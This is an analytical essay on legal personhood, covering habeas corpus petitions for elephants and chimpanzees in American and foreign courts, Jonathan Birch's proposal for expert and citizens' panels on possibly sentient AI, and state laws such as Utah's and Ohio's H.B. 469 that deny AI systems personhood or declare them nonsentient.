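The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit group, has tried to use habeas corpus for animals in several states. Animal welfare laws are of little help to the group because it usually cannot show that a zoo has broken them. Habeas corpus also lets one person petition on behalf of another, so an elephant does not have to sue for itself. The group claims only one right, bodily liberty. It bases this claim on evidence that elephants and chimpanzees are autonomous, meaning that they direct their own behaviour instead of reacting by reflex. It wants zoos to send the animals to sanctuaries, not release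 them.

Its best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. She was the first elephant known to recognise herself in a mirror. Two other elephants fatally injured her first companion, and the zoo put down her second after an illness. It then kept Happy apart from its only other elephant. The zoo's chief veterinarian said that Happy was healthy and that moving her would cause her great stress.

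### Happy's case in New York

Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for a majority of five against two in New York's highest court. Her main arguments were these:

1. The writ protects human beings because they are humans with liberty rights that the law recognises.
2. Legal persons can bear duties as well as hold rights, and animals cannot. Companies are legal persons, but they have duties, and even they cannot use this writ.
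3. The writ frees people from unlawful detention, whereas Happy would only move from one lawful confinement to another.
4. A ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", since it would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership.

Judge Rivera, dissenting, called the first argument question-begging, and Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) also finds the majority's rationale "largely circular". They are right that it restates the conclusion. A familiar difficulty with the second argument is that babies and people with severe dementia cannot bear duties either. The majority answered that humans can bear duties as a species. Judge Wilson, the other dissenter, replied that people give rights to babies because they want to, and could do the same for animals. There are good reasons to protect every human being without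 testing anyone's abilities, but they don't explain why no other animal could ever qualify.

Both dissenters thought Happy could use the writ. Wilson would have sent the case back for a hearing so a judge could weigh the value of keeping her in the zoo against the value of moving her, while Rivera thought the evidence was already strong enough to order the transfer. Both pointed to cases in which courts had used the writ to change custody, especially of children, so the majority's third argument is also open to doubt. Happy stayed at the zoo, and vets euthanised her in 2026, according to Civil Beat.

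### Colorado and Michigan

The group's next major defeat came in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), which concerned five elderly African elephants. Six justices held unanimously that the state's habeas corpus statute covers only human beings, because it refers to "any person". They said that extending the word to animals would be a "monumental change in the law", which they would expect the legislature to make explicitly.

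The court is surely correct about what legislators meant, although the state's general definition of "person" does not quite settle the point, since it includes companies and any "other legal entity". Justin Marceau, a law professor whose organisation supported the petition, objected that the court had excluded animals arbitrarily, "simply because of who they are" (Merrill, *Elephants denied 'personhood' must sue to leave Colorado zoo*). His objection applies more to the statute than to the court's reading of it.

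Legal personhood alone might not have helped these elephants, because habeas corpus applies only to unlawful detention. The trial judge accepted, for the purposes of the zoo's motion to dismiss, that they would be better off in a sanctuary, but he still found that the zoo was not breaking any legal standard.

In Michigan the group petitioned on behalf of seven chimpanzees. Judge Ackerman (2025) wrote for a three-judge Court of Appeals panel in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. Neither the state constitution nor the statute explains who counts as a person, so the panel looked to the common law, the law judges have built up case by case. *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case* (Simpson, 2025) quotes the panel's conclusion that the common law treats animals as property. The panel found no exception for intelligent animals and said that such an exception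 would have "no natural stopping point". It added that chimpanzees cannot give up some of their natural liberty to live under a community's laws, as people do in social contract theories.

The panel also said that any significant change to the common law should come from the state's highest court. That court declined to hear an appeal in July 2026. Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) describes the one-sentence order as unsigned. Justice Welch, dissenting in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), questioned whether an eighteenth-century jurist's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She also pointed out that the social contract argument would exclude some humans. In August the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) asked the court to reconsider.

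The Michigan court that considered the question thought a higher court should make any change, but the higher court declined to consider the question. The trial court had not required the zoo to respond, so nobody had tested the evidence about the chimpanzees. *Elan-Cane* left a similar gap in British law.

### Three reasons for leaving personhood to the legislature

The first reason is that if a statute defines who may use the writ of habeas corpus, a court must apply that definition, even if it thinks elephants deserve better. This is not deference to the legislature's judgment about elephants, because Colorado's legislators never made one. The argument depends on how far the statute controls the writ, so it is strong in Colorado but weaker in New York, where the majority conceded that the courts "ultimately define the scope" of the writ. A legislature can also rule out nonhuman personhood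 in advance, as Utah has tried to do with a statute that is now being challenged in court.

The second reason is institutional competence, which combines the epistemic and democratic grounds for deference. The epistemic ground was weak in Happy's case. Hardly anyone disputed what elephants can do, and the factual dispute was over whether Happy would suffer more from staying or moving. As Wilson said, trial judges are well equipped to hear conflicting experts on such questions.

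The democratic ground for deference was stronger, because people disagree about how far an elephant's liberty should count against human interests. New York's legislature had also considered elephants recently, banning their use in entertainment in 2017 but exempting accredited zoos. That law deserves some weight, although it does not settle whether an elephant may ever challenge her confinement. It deserves less weight on Ely's theory, since elephants have no part in electing legislators.

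The third reason is fear of consequences. The majority's most effective question in *Breheny* was about pigs and chickens, which farmers often confine far more tightly than Happy. The dissenters answered that breeding has adapted domestic animals to life with people. That hardly shows that a hen suits a small cage, though it may be true of a dog in a house. Wilson was more persuasive on the predicted flood of cases. In the year after an English court freed an enslaved man in 1772, only two more enslaved people gained their freedom through the writ, both by settlement.

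If many animals do suffer in confinement, the cost of changing this affects who should make the change, but it doesn't show that the animals have no claim. A legislature can phase out a type of cage over ten years and compensate farmers, while a judge hearing one habeas petition can do little more than grant or refuse it. This difference is a better argument for judicial restraint than the prediction of social upheaval.

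Keeping the three reasons apart helps because different events would defeat each one. An amended statute would remove the first, and experience from places that had recognised some animals' rights could weaken the third. The Colorado court acknowledged the concern about consequences but said that the legislature's intention mattered far more. The reasons are harder to separate in *Breheny*, so it is unclear whether a narrow and workable test for elephants would have changed the majority's mind.

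### Can judges develop the writ?

The usual reply to all three reasons is that judges created habeas corpus and may therefore develop it. Athar Minallah, a former judge of Pakistan's Supreme Court, and the Harvard law professor Kristen Stilt made this argument in the Los Angeles Times in support of two elephants in Honolulu. Neither is neutral, since Minallah once ordered an elephant's release and Stilt filed a brief for the Honolulu elephants.

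The dissenters' argument has good historical support. In 1772 an English court freed James Somerset, whose owner was about to ship him to Jamaica for sale. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight people whom a slaveholder had brought into the state on her way to Texas. The *Breheny* majority called the dissenters' comparison with slavery "odious", but the dissenters used it to show that habeas corpus had reached captives to whom the law gave few rights or none, not to equate enslaved people with elephants.

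The Michigan panel gave a better answer. It reasoned that slavery treated human persons as property, so judges who freed enslaved people were correcting a failure to respect human beings. The two slavery cases also had a firmer legal basis than Happy's. Lord Mansfield, who freed Somerset, said that only positive law, meaning enacted law, could support slavery, and New York had a statute freeing slaves whose owners brought them into the state. Happy's zoo, by contrast, held her under statutes that allow zoos to keep elephants.

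The cases about married women and children are closer to the elephant's. The law gave husbands and fathers authority over their wives and children, but judges sometimes used habeas corpus to remove them from abusive men. The cases do not prove that the writ covers elephants, since they involved human beings, but they weaken the claim that it can never help a captive held under general legal authority.

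The reply therefore rebuts any suggestion that New York's judges lacked the power to act. It is much weaker in Colorado, where a statute limits the writ. And having the power to develop the law does not mean that a court should use it. In 2021, without waiting for the legislature, the New York court let a grandmother claim damages for the shock of seeing her grandchild killed. But adding grandparents to the immediate family is a much smaller step than letting another species claim liberty.

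### Hawaiʻi, Pittsburgh and the search for a limit

In 2024, a trial judge dismissed a petition on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants in Honolulu, because state law limits "persons" to human individuals. The Intermediate Court of Appeals affirmed the dismissal in January 2026. Civil Beat reports that the appellate judges suggested lobbying the legislature.

The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard argument on 9 November 2026. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a "slippery slope" and said the court would have to set "reasonable parameters" if it extended the writ.

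One of the group's lawyers had told Civil Beat that it was concentrating on great apes, elephants and perhaps dolphins and their relatives, the species for which it has the scientific evidence. That limit would keep the first cases few, but the list of species would grow as scientists studied more animals. A test based on autonomy would also leave out animals that suffer but plan very little. Wilson's dissent has the same tension, because it quotes Jeremy Bentham's view that what matters is whether animals can suffer but relies heavily on Happy's intelligence and self-awareness.

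Wilson's test also considered the conditions of confinement. He thought elephants living together in an 1,800-acre safari park might well lose a case that Happy could win. This limit is more sensible than one based on species alone, because it depends on what confinement does to the animal, but it also makes the question about pigs harder to avoid.

In Pittsburgh, the group petitioned on behalf of five African elephants, and in January 2026 Judge Mary McGinley issued a habeas corpus order. WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group's lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo* reports that she set a hearing for 28 January on the zoo's motion to dismiss. If the motion failed, the zoo would have to justify the confinement at a full hearing on 2 March. The group described the order as the third of its kind for animals in American history.

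An order to show cause requires the captor to justify the confinement, but it does not establish that the animal is a person. In 2015 a New York judge made a university defend its confinement of two laboratory chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, and then ruled in the university's favour. Public pressure later led the university to send the chimpanzees to a sanctuary. A judge who is unsure about personhood can therefore hear the captor's reasons. However, a zoo may fairly object to paying for a hearing that the animal could not win.

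### Courts that acted

Judges in Argentina, Pakistan and Ecuador have been bolder than their American colleagues, but most of them could rely on a legal text that the Americans lacked.

| Animal | Court | Main text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra, an orangutan | Buenos Aires city court, 2015 | Law against cruelty to animals | City ordered to improve her conditions |
| Cecilia, a chimpanzee | Mendoza criminal court, 2016 | Constitutional right to a healthy environment | Transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil |
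| Kaavan, an elephant | Islamabad High Court, 2020 | Cruelty statute and constitutional right to life | Transfer to a sanctuary in Cambodia |
| Estrellita, a woolly monkey | Constitutional Court of Ecuador, 2022 | Constitutional rights of nature | Violation found after her death |

Sandra's case began with a habeas corpus petition. In 2014 a federal court remarked briefly that animals hold rights, and many newspapers wrongly reported that it had freed her. A year later, in a separate constitutional action, Judge Elena Liberatori declared Sandra a non-human person. The judge relied partly on an Argentine cruelty law that describes mistreated animals as "victims". This is a weak basis for personhood, because a legislature can punish cruelty without giving the animal a right of its own.

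The judge in Cecilia's case granted habeas corpus. She connected the chimpanzee's welfare with the public's constitutional right to a healthy environment, and used the writ because Argentine law had no procedure for an animal in Cecilia's position. She also urged the provincial legislature to deal with the zoo's other animals. Argentina remains a major cattle producer, so the ruling did not bring the upheaval that American judges fear. This is only modest evidence against their fear, because an Argentine trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts as a ruling of New York's highest court would.

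Kaavan had spent 35 years in Islamabad's zoo, the last eight of them alone. Minallah, then chief justice of the Islamabad High Court, wrote that animals have "natural rights which ought to be recognized". He also drew on Pakistan's cruelty statute of 1890 and reasoned that the constitutional right to life depends partly on how people treat other living things. A narrower ruling on cruelty might have sufficed to move Kaavan. The court in *Breheny* could not have ruled on that basis, because the petitioners did not dispute that the zoo had complied with welfare law.

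Wilson cited a 2017 Colombian decision that granted habeas corpus to a bear. Another chamber of the same court soon overturned it, and in 2020 Colombia's Constitutional Court confirmed that the writ was not available to animals. Colombian law already described animals as sentient beings, but the court did not think this made them eligible for a remedy designed for people.

Ecuador's judges had the strongest text to rely on, a constitution approved by voters in 2008 that gives rights to nature itself. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived in a librarian's home for 18 years when officials seized her and took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, unaware that she had died, petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back. The Constitutional Court held that the rights of nature can protect an individual wild animal. It found that taking Estrellita from the wild had violated her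 rights, as had the officials' failure to consider her needs before moving her.

The court accepted that people may go on using animals for food, so it did not have to choose between denying rights to all animals and ending farming. It also told the country's ombudsman to draft a bill on animal rights and the National Assembly to debate it within two years, which left legislators to settle most of the details.

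## Who should decide on protections for possibly sentient AI

Ecuador's legislators could ask vets what a woolly monkey needs, but nobody can say with comparable authority what an AI system needs, or whether it needs anything. The decision on whether to protect AI systems, and how, could fall to a legislature, a specialist regulator, a court, a panel of ordinary citizens or the company that built the system. A judge reviewing that decision would owe very different amounts of deference depending on who made it.

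One detailed proposal splits the decision between experts and citizens. It comes from Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, which also covers animals, embryos and people with brain injuries. He starts from three principles:

1. People have a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the precautions fall short of what is proportionate.
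2. Failing to consider such precautions when a decision puts a sentience candidate at risk is reckless or negligent. People will disagree about what is proportionate, but they should reach a decision and not leave the matter open indefinitely.
3. Informed, democratic and inclusive processes should settle what is proportionate, and should return to the question periodically and whenever important new evidence appears.

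The principles don't guarantee protection, because a panel may conclude that no precaution is proportionate.

### Experts first, then citizens

Under Birch's scheme, experts decide whether a system is a sentience candidate. For a system to qualify, the evidence must make it irresponsible to ignore the possibility of sentience, and must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions.

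AI makes the experts' task unusually hard because training can produce the signs of sentience they look for, as well as claims to have feelings. Birch calls this the gaming problem. He would discount such signs and look for "deep computational markers" instead. One such marker would be evidence that a system had recreated a "global workspace" without anyone designing it to. A global workspace is the brain-wide sharing of information that one leading theory identifies with consciousness.

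Once the experts have named a candidate, a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, selected at random to resemble the population, judges what response is proportionate. Birch gives this task to citizens because he fears a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers settle a moral trade-off without anyone noticing. His example is the British government's decision to close schools in March 2020. By recommending closure, epidemiologists implicitly judged that protecting hospitals mattered more than the harm to children. Birch objects that nobody had authorised them to make that judgment, though he doesn't say they were wrong. He would not authorise professional ethicists to make it either.

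Elected politicians would keep the power to make law, but Birch doubts they would give these questions enough attention, partly because election campaigns bundle many issues.

### Putting a licence through the four tests

Suppose that a company trains an AI system by penalising its mistakes. Experts find that the system is a sentience candidate and that long runs of penalties produce an internal state that may be distress. Officials publish a list of possible responses, to which outsiders can add, and a panel then meets for about six days. It has four options:

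- a voluntary code of practice
- a licence that caps the length of these runs and requires independent review
- a moratorium on the method
- further training that stops the system from showing signs of distress

The panel first considers whether each response is permissible in principle. Birch would exclude anything that violates an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture, but keep measures that restrict qualified rights. The licence and the moratorium restrict a company's right to use its property, which is a qualified right, so they stay on the list. The panel can also reject a lawful option on moral grounds. It might well reject the further training, which would hide the evidence without relieving any distress.

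The next test is adequacy, which requires a response to reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if no response can, to reduce it as much as possible. Experts estimate the reduction in ordinary language and state how confident they are. They might report medium confidence that the licence would make distress unlikely, and low confidence that the voluntary code would change anything. The panel decides what level of risk is acceptable. Suppose it accepts the licence and the moratorium as adequate and drops the code.

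The third test is reasonable necessity, which rules out harms and burdens beyond those needed for an adequate response. The moratorium fails this test because the licence is adequate and less burdensome.

Finally, the panel checks whether the licence is consistent with how similar risks are treated and whether it might create new dangers. British researchers need a licence to experiment on living vertebrates, so there is a precedent for licensing AI research. But if the penalties also taught the system to refuse dangerous requests, capping them could put people at risk, and the panel would have to reconsider the licence's terms.

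The result depends heavily on the second test. If the panel had accepted only a negligible risk, the licence would have failed and the moratorium would have become necessary despite its burdens. Courts end a proportionality review by asking whether the measure strikes a fair balance, but Birch's tests have no separate step for this. The panel therefore has to consider those burdens when it decides how much risk to accept, and a judge reading its report should check that it did.

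Birch leans towards licensing. He would require companies to justify the work to an independent panel, disclose how many sentience candidates they create, and immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal. He thinks the moratorium proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience, deserves debate but may go further than necessary. The scope of either proposal is hard to set. A rule based on current theories of consciousness would cover simulations of simple nervous systems but not the chatbots that people argue about, and a rule broad enough to include chatbots would cover nearly the whole industry. Birch accepts the broad scope for licensing because a code of practice is much less burdensome than a ban.

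### The Irish Citizens' Assembly and other panels

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which considered abortion, is the best-known citizens' panel on a divisive moral question. The Irish parliament set it up in 2016 with a Supreme Court judge as chair and 99 members, whom a polling company recruited to reflect the electorate. Over five weekends, the members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, listened to recorded accounts from women affected by the law, and discussed the evidence in small groups.

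In April 2017 they voted by secret ballot. Eighty-seven per cent said that the constitutional ban should not stay as it was, and 57 per cent wanted the constitution to let parliament decide the law. Sixty-four per cent said the law should allow abortion for any reason, though they differed over the time limit. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to replace the ban with a clause allowing parliament to legislate, on a turnout of 64 per cent.

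The Assembly's 64 per cent and the voters' 66.4 per cent are close partly by coincidence, because the two groups answered different questions. But the Assembly came much nearer to public opinion than many politicians had expected. Opinion may already have moved, so the comparison doesn't show that the Assembly changed anyone's mind. The Assembly shows that a random sample of citizens can work through a bitter dispute and produce proposals that politicians will put to a vote.

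Less of this applies to AI. Irish citizens knew a great deal about pregnancy, and nobody doubted that the women whose accounts they heard could suffer. Members of an AI panel would have to decide whether to protect something that may have no experiences at all and whose own testimony would be poor evidence. The Assembly also had a fixed constitutional text to consider, whereas AI systems change every few months.

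Birch draws more on panels about technical subjects. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions at public dialogues on genome editing in farm animals for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. He reports that panel members deferred to experts on the science but disagreed with them about values. They saw, for example, that editing animals to resist disease could entrench intensive farming. This is encouraging, although Birch was one of the experts and based his view on his own experience of the dialogues.

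He is more critical of Climate Assembly UK. Experts drew up the options, and as far as he can tell they left out radical ones such as the Green Party's plan for a carbon tax of £500 per tonne. Ninety-nine per cent of members supported forests and better forest management, but that gave the government little guidance, because party promises at the time ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. If a panel on AI were asked whether developers should "treat possibly sentient systems responsibly", a similar majority would probably agree, and the result would give just as little guidance.

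Surveys give some idea of the opinions that panel members might start with. In a 2025 paper, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 per cent. More people supported than opposed welfare protections for such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals. The respondents had not heard evidence or debated with one another, so a panel might reach quite different conclusions.

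### Do the experts decide too much?

*Sentience and society*, the commentary that found values within the science, credits Birch's approach with many virtues but calls for democratic ways of examining those values. They enter into the definition of a sentience candidate, which requires experts to make a moral judgment about which possibilities it would be "irresponsible to ignore". The phrase "realistic possibility" isn't neutral either. On a scale that British officials use, it starts at a probability of 40 per cent. Birch thinks that threshold is far too high, but an expert panel that adopted it would exclude a system with a 30 per cent chance of being sentient.

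Birch knows that experts can get this wrong. He told 80,000 Hours about an American task force that declared in 1994 that patients in a persistent vegetative state could not feel pain, although the science of consciousness barely existed then. He suspects that its members feared the consequences of admitting doubt. He wants experts to state how uncertain they are, and LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026) quotes him as saying that such honesty makes his own reports "robust and authoritative". He concedes that some value judgments will remain in the experts' evidence, but says these will not dictate policy and any panel member can question them.

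This reply works for systems that reach the panel, but not for those the experts have screened out. A legislature could reduce the problem by choosing the threshold itself, after public debate, and asking the experts only how likely sentience is. Rudner's argument about inductive risk would still apply to their estimate, but the legislature would have made the most important value judgment publicly.

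The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins argues that the science of sentience and the politics of welfare require irreconcilably different standards of evidence. Birch (2022), in *Sentience and the science-policy interface*, replies that this science, like any other, provides evidence without certainty, and that such evidence still improves practical decisions. He seems right, because a government that waits for certainty will in practice offer no protection.

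### Can a panel be trusted with AI?

Panel members may judge a chatbot by how it makes them feel. IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* reports that Birch expects people to attribute sentience to chatbots that merely imitate it. His division of work offers some protection, since the panel does not decide whether the system is sentient. But someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may tolerate less risk to it than the evidence warrants. Organisers could ask members about such attachments, though excluding everyone who uses a chatbot would make the panel unrepresentative.

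Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect the opposite bias, towards established human interests. They point out that if insects have a 10 per cent chance of being one-millionth as sentient as people, a panel that represented every species in proportion would have about a hundred members for insects for every one for humans. No government would convene such a panel. Birch would let members co-opt people to speak for animals or AI systems but would not require it, because the public must have confidence in the result. This is realistic, but it leaves the decision to represent animals or AI systems with people who may lose by it.

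They also doubt that ordinary people could master the technical disputes, or that enough people would serve if every proposal and new finding required another panel. Birch replies that panel members need to understand risk and their own values, not neuroscience. The worry about finding enough people is harder to dismiss, because companies release new systems so quickly. One panel could set rules for a whole class of systems, and a regulator could then apply them.

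Scholars also disagree about what caution means. Birch argues that treating sentient beings as if they felt nothing tends to cause terrible harm, while the opposite mistake is often less serious and easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a person can be just as cautious about restricting human liberty, which would put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. Birch has the better argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as a cap on training runs, but the cautious course is much less clear for a moratorium that would delay medical research.

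In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, Adenitire worries that searching for principles acceptable to everyone will produce only minimal protection. Birch's first principle is indeed thin, and he offers it as a minimum that people with very different moral views can agree on. A panel can go further, but the principles do not require it to.

### The missing mandate

Voters do not elect a citizens' panel and cannot remove it. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that it is undemocratic to expect the public to follow a panel whose reasoning it has not shared. If a panel recommended compulsory veganism after hearing all the arguments, it would be wrong to impose this on an unconvinced public and unrealistic to ask voters to approve it merely because the panel did.

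Birch replies that his panels would only advise, and would start from a duty that nearly everyone accepts. He thinks elected representatives have good reason to follow a panel's advice if it is compatible with their main policies. If the advice conflicts with those policies, for example if a panel recommends a moratorium and the government won office promising to invest in AI, he proposes a referendum as a last resort.

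The exception may be broader than it looks, because many governments treat AI as central to their economic plans and could reject a panel's most demanding proposals on this ground. A referendum would then decide the matter, as happened in Ireland. But Birch accepts that states cannot keep holding referendums on a scientific question when the evidence keeps changing.

### What each body can claim

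| Body | Ground for deference | What would forfeit it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Democratic, and epistemic if it took evidence | Never deciding the question, or relying on untested factual claims |
| Citizens' panel | Limited democratic ground, as a representative and informed sample | Skewed membership, or a shortlist that left out serious options |
| Expert regulator | Epistemic, with an indirect democratic ground through its statute | Dependence on companies' own accounts, or reasons that ignore the evidence |
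| Trial court | Epistemic, for facts it has tested by cross-examination | Findings that newer systems or research have overtaken |
| Developer | Neither, though its technical evidence may deserve weight | Secrecy, or evidence shaped by its financial interest |

The legislature has the strongest claim to decide the moral question, but Ely's argument weakens that claim because AI systems can't vote. A law that adopted a panel's proposal after an independent expert report would deserve more deference than one passed without a proposal or a report. If the legislature rejected the panel's proposal, its decision should still outweigh the panel's, provided that the legislature answered the panel's reasons.

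A regulator could apply the law to individual systems, as the fertility authority does with embryo research. It would need access to training records, because otherwise it would know little more than the company chose to disclose. A court is badly placed to write a code of practice for training AI, but it can compel a company to produce documents and its engineers to testify under oath. An appeal court would have reason to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact on this evidence, but not to the judge's view of how much an AI system's distress should matter.

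Developers can act before any of these bodies. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare. Birch encourages organisations to run their own panels, or at least to ask whether they could justify a decision to one, but he regards an imagined panel as a poor substitute for a real one. Letting a model leave a conversation costs a company very little, so a court would learn more from how the company behaved when an expert report put a profitable training method at risk, and from whether it let outsiders see the report.

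## Reviewing a law that declares AI nonsentient

Some developers are experimenting with small protections for their models, but several American states have barred AI systems from legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026, by 94 votes to 2. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, surveys these measures in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). He lists further bills as pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Some of these may already have lapsed, because several of those legislatures finish their sessions by early summer.

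These exclusionary laws differ in what they exclude. Utah's law is about who can hold rights, while Ohio's bill also includes a claim about what AI systems experience.

### Utah's list of eleven

The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) provides that "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. AI is first on the list, which also includes bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals and weather. The chapter contains no findings and no date for review, and it does not mention sentience.

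AI seems to have been an afterthought in Utah's bill. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told a committee about "a beloved elephant in New York City", meaning Happy, and much of the press coverage was about campaigners seeking rights for the Great Salt Lake. Every member of the public who commented at the House committee hearing opposed the bill, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025). Rost reports that the Washington, South Carolina and Missouri bills copy Utah's list and definitions, and that most of these states never debated AI consciousness as a separate issue. A court reading the legislative record would therefore find some debate about elephants and lakes, but very little about AI.

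How much Utah's law excludes depends on what "legal personhood" means. The statute defines it as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, such as a company. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues that anything with a single legal right is a legal person. If so, Utah cannot give an AI system any rights while the law stands. The state could still protect AI systems by placing duties on people, as animal cruelty laws do.

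### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) in September 2025. It was still pending when Rost wrote, and it will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" in Ohio law. No system could be a legal person, "nor be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

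The bill also prevents AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It makes the owner or user responsible for harm that a system causes, and a developer or manufacturer liable if a defect caused the harm. Any attempt to hold the system itself liable would be void.

H.B. 469 defines AI to cover any system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, whether or not it is called "artificial general intelligence" or "artificial superintelligence", so its declaration of nonsentience also applies to machines that nobody has built yet. Strohacker (2025), a legislative lawyer, points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill also defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour its makers did not program, but never uses the term. The drafting error is small, but unplanned properties would make a permanent declaration risky.

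### Liability, status and experience

The liability rules are the easiest to defend. They divide the losses from harm caused by AI systems among people and companies, all of whom can lobby or vote for a different rule, so the democratic ground for deference is strong. Ohio's bill is still open to criticism because it makes a user responsible even when the system was used as intended. Oklahoma's sponsor said his bill would stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", but Ohio's could shift some of them onto customers. That is a reason to amend the Ohio bill, but it gives a court little reason to interfere.

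Holding people liable for harm their AI systems cause doesn't depend on whether those systems feel anything. Ohio already makes dog owners pay for injuries their dogs cause, without declaring dogs nonsentient.

Deference to the ban on personhood also rests mainly on the democratic ground. Hardly anyone doubts that elephants are sentient, yet the Colorado Supreme Court left their personhood to the legislature. Colorado's legislators had never considered the question, so a legislature that has expressly refused personhood has a better claim to deference. Ely's argument weakens that claim somewhat, because AI systems have no vote. Utah's claim would be stronger if its legislators had discussed AI separately from other candidates for personhood, such as the weather.

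A declaration that AI systems are nonsentient can rest only on the epistemic ground, because a vote cannot make a statement about experience true. The bill cites no evidence for the declaration. According to Rost, when someone asked the sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image, and said that moral agency comes from this. The doctrine doesn't answer the question, because a dog can be in pain without being made in God's image or being a moral agent.

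Because the bill declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes", it would do more than deny them legal personhood. This would be so even if the declaration were only a legal fiction, as a supporter might argue. Statutes often tell officials to treat something as true for a limited purpose, and a judge could read this one as "treat AI systems as if they were nonsentient", but its purpose is not limited. Animals in Ohio are not legal persons either, but cruelty law protects them because they can suffer. The declaration would deny that basis for protection to every AI system, including one that experts had identified as a sentience candidate.

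Ohio could achieve its stated aims with a shorter bill that makes people and companies liable for the harm their AI systems cause, denies the systems personhood, and states that the legislature takes no position on whether any of them has experiences.

### What the researchers think

The survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues gives Ohio some support on present systems. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist at 1 per cent by the end of 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. Rost attributes a range of "25 to 30 percent" to the researchers, but the higher figure came from the public.

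These opinions are weak evidence about sentience itself, since people who build AI systems are not necessarily experts on consciousness. The numbers are also estimates of the chance that some such system will exist, not that a particular chatbot is sentient. But they show that the people closest to the technology don't share Ohio's certainty about its future.

Rost thinks that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and that the figures do not call for precautions. The second point is debatable, because people insure their houses against fires far less likely than one in four, and Birch would want somebody to consider precautions that require little well before the probability reached that level. Rost's main objection holds either way, because the legislature would have passed the same text whether it was right or wrong, and would have no way to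 find out which.

He also mentions research that Anthropic published in April 2026 on emotion-like representations inside its model that affect the model's behaviour. The researchers cautioned that this does not show whether language models feel anything. Anthropic was also studying its own product. A court could not treat the findings as proof of sentience, but it could ask whether a legislature that had declared the the matter closed had read them.

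### The suit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project and a Salt Lake City lawyer, Joel Ban, sued the state, its governor and its attorney general in January 2025. Their main claim, in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, is that the law violates the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges have always developed the common law, and in doing so have recognised rights in entities that previously had none.
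2. Deciding whether to recognise such a right is therefore a core judicial function.
3. The law tells every Utah court, now and in future, how to answer that question.
4. So the legislature has taken over a function that belongs to the courts.

The plaintiffs also claim, under other clauses of the state constitution, that the law is effectively irrevocable, that it wrongly decides cases that judges should decide, and that it has made pet trusts unenforceable. In these trusts, an owner leaves money for an animal's care, and the plaintiffs say the animal must be a legal person to benefit.

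In *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, the Office of the Utah Attorney General answers the separation-of-powers argument by citing a 2019 decision in which the Utah Supreme Court accepted that the legislature may change or reverse the common law. The office also points out that a later legislature can amend or repeal the ban.

The state's argument seems stronger. The plaintiffs rely on another case from 2019, in which the same court struck down a law that let a state agency block individual malpractice suits. That law let someone other than a judge end a particular claim, whereas the personhood law changes the general rule that judges apply. The claim that the personhood law is irrevocable is even weaker. Utah's definition of a "governmental entity" includes the legislature, so the legislature has formally forbidden itself to recognise AI persons, but it could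 lift that prohibition with an ordinary vote.

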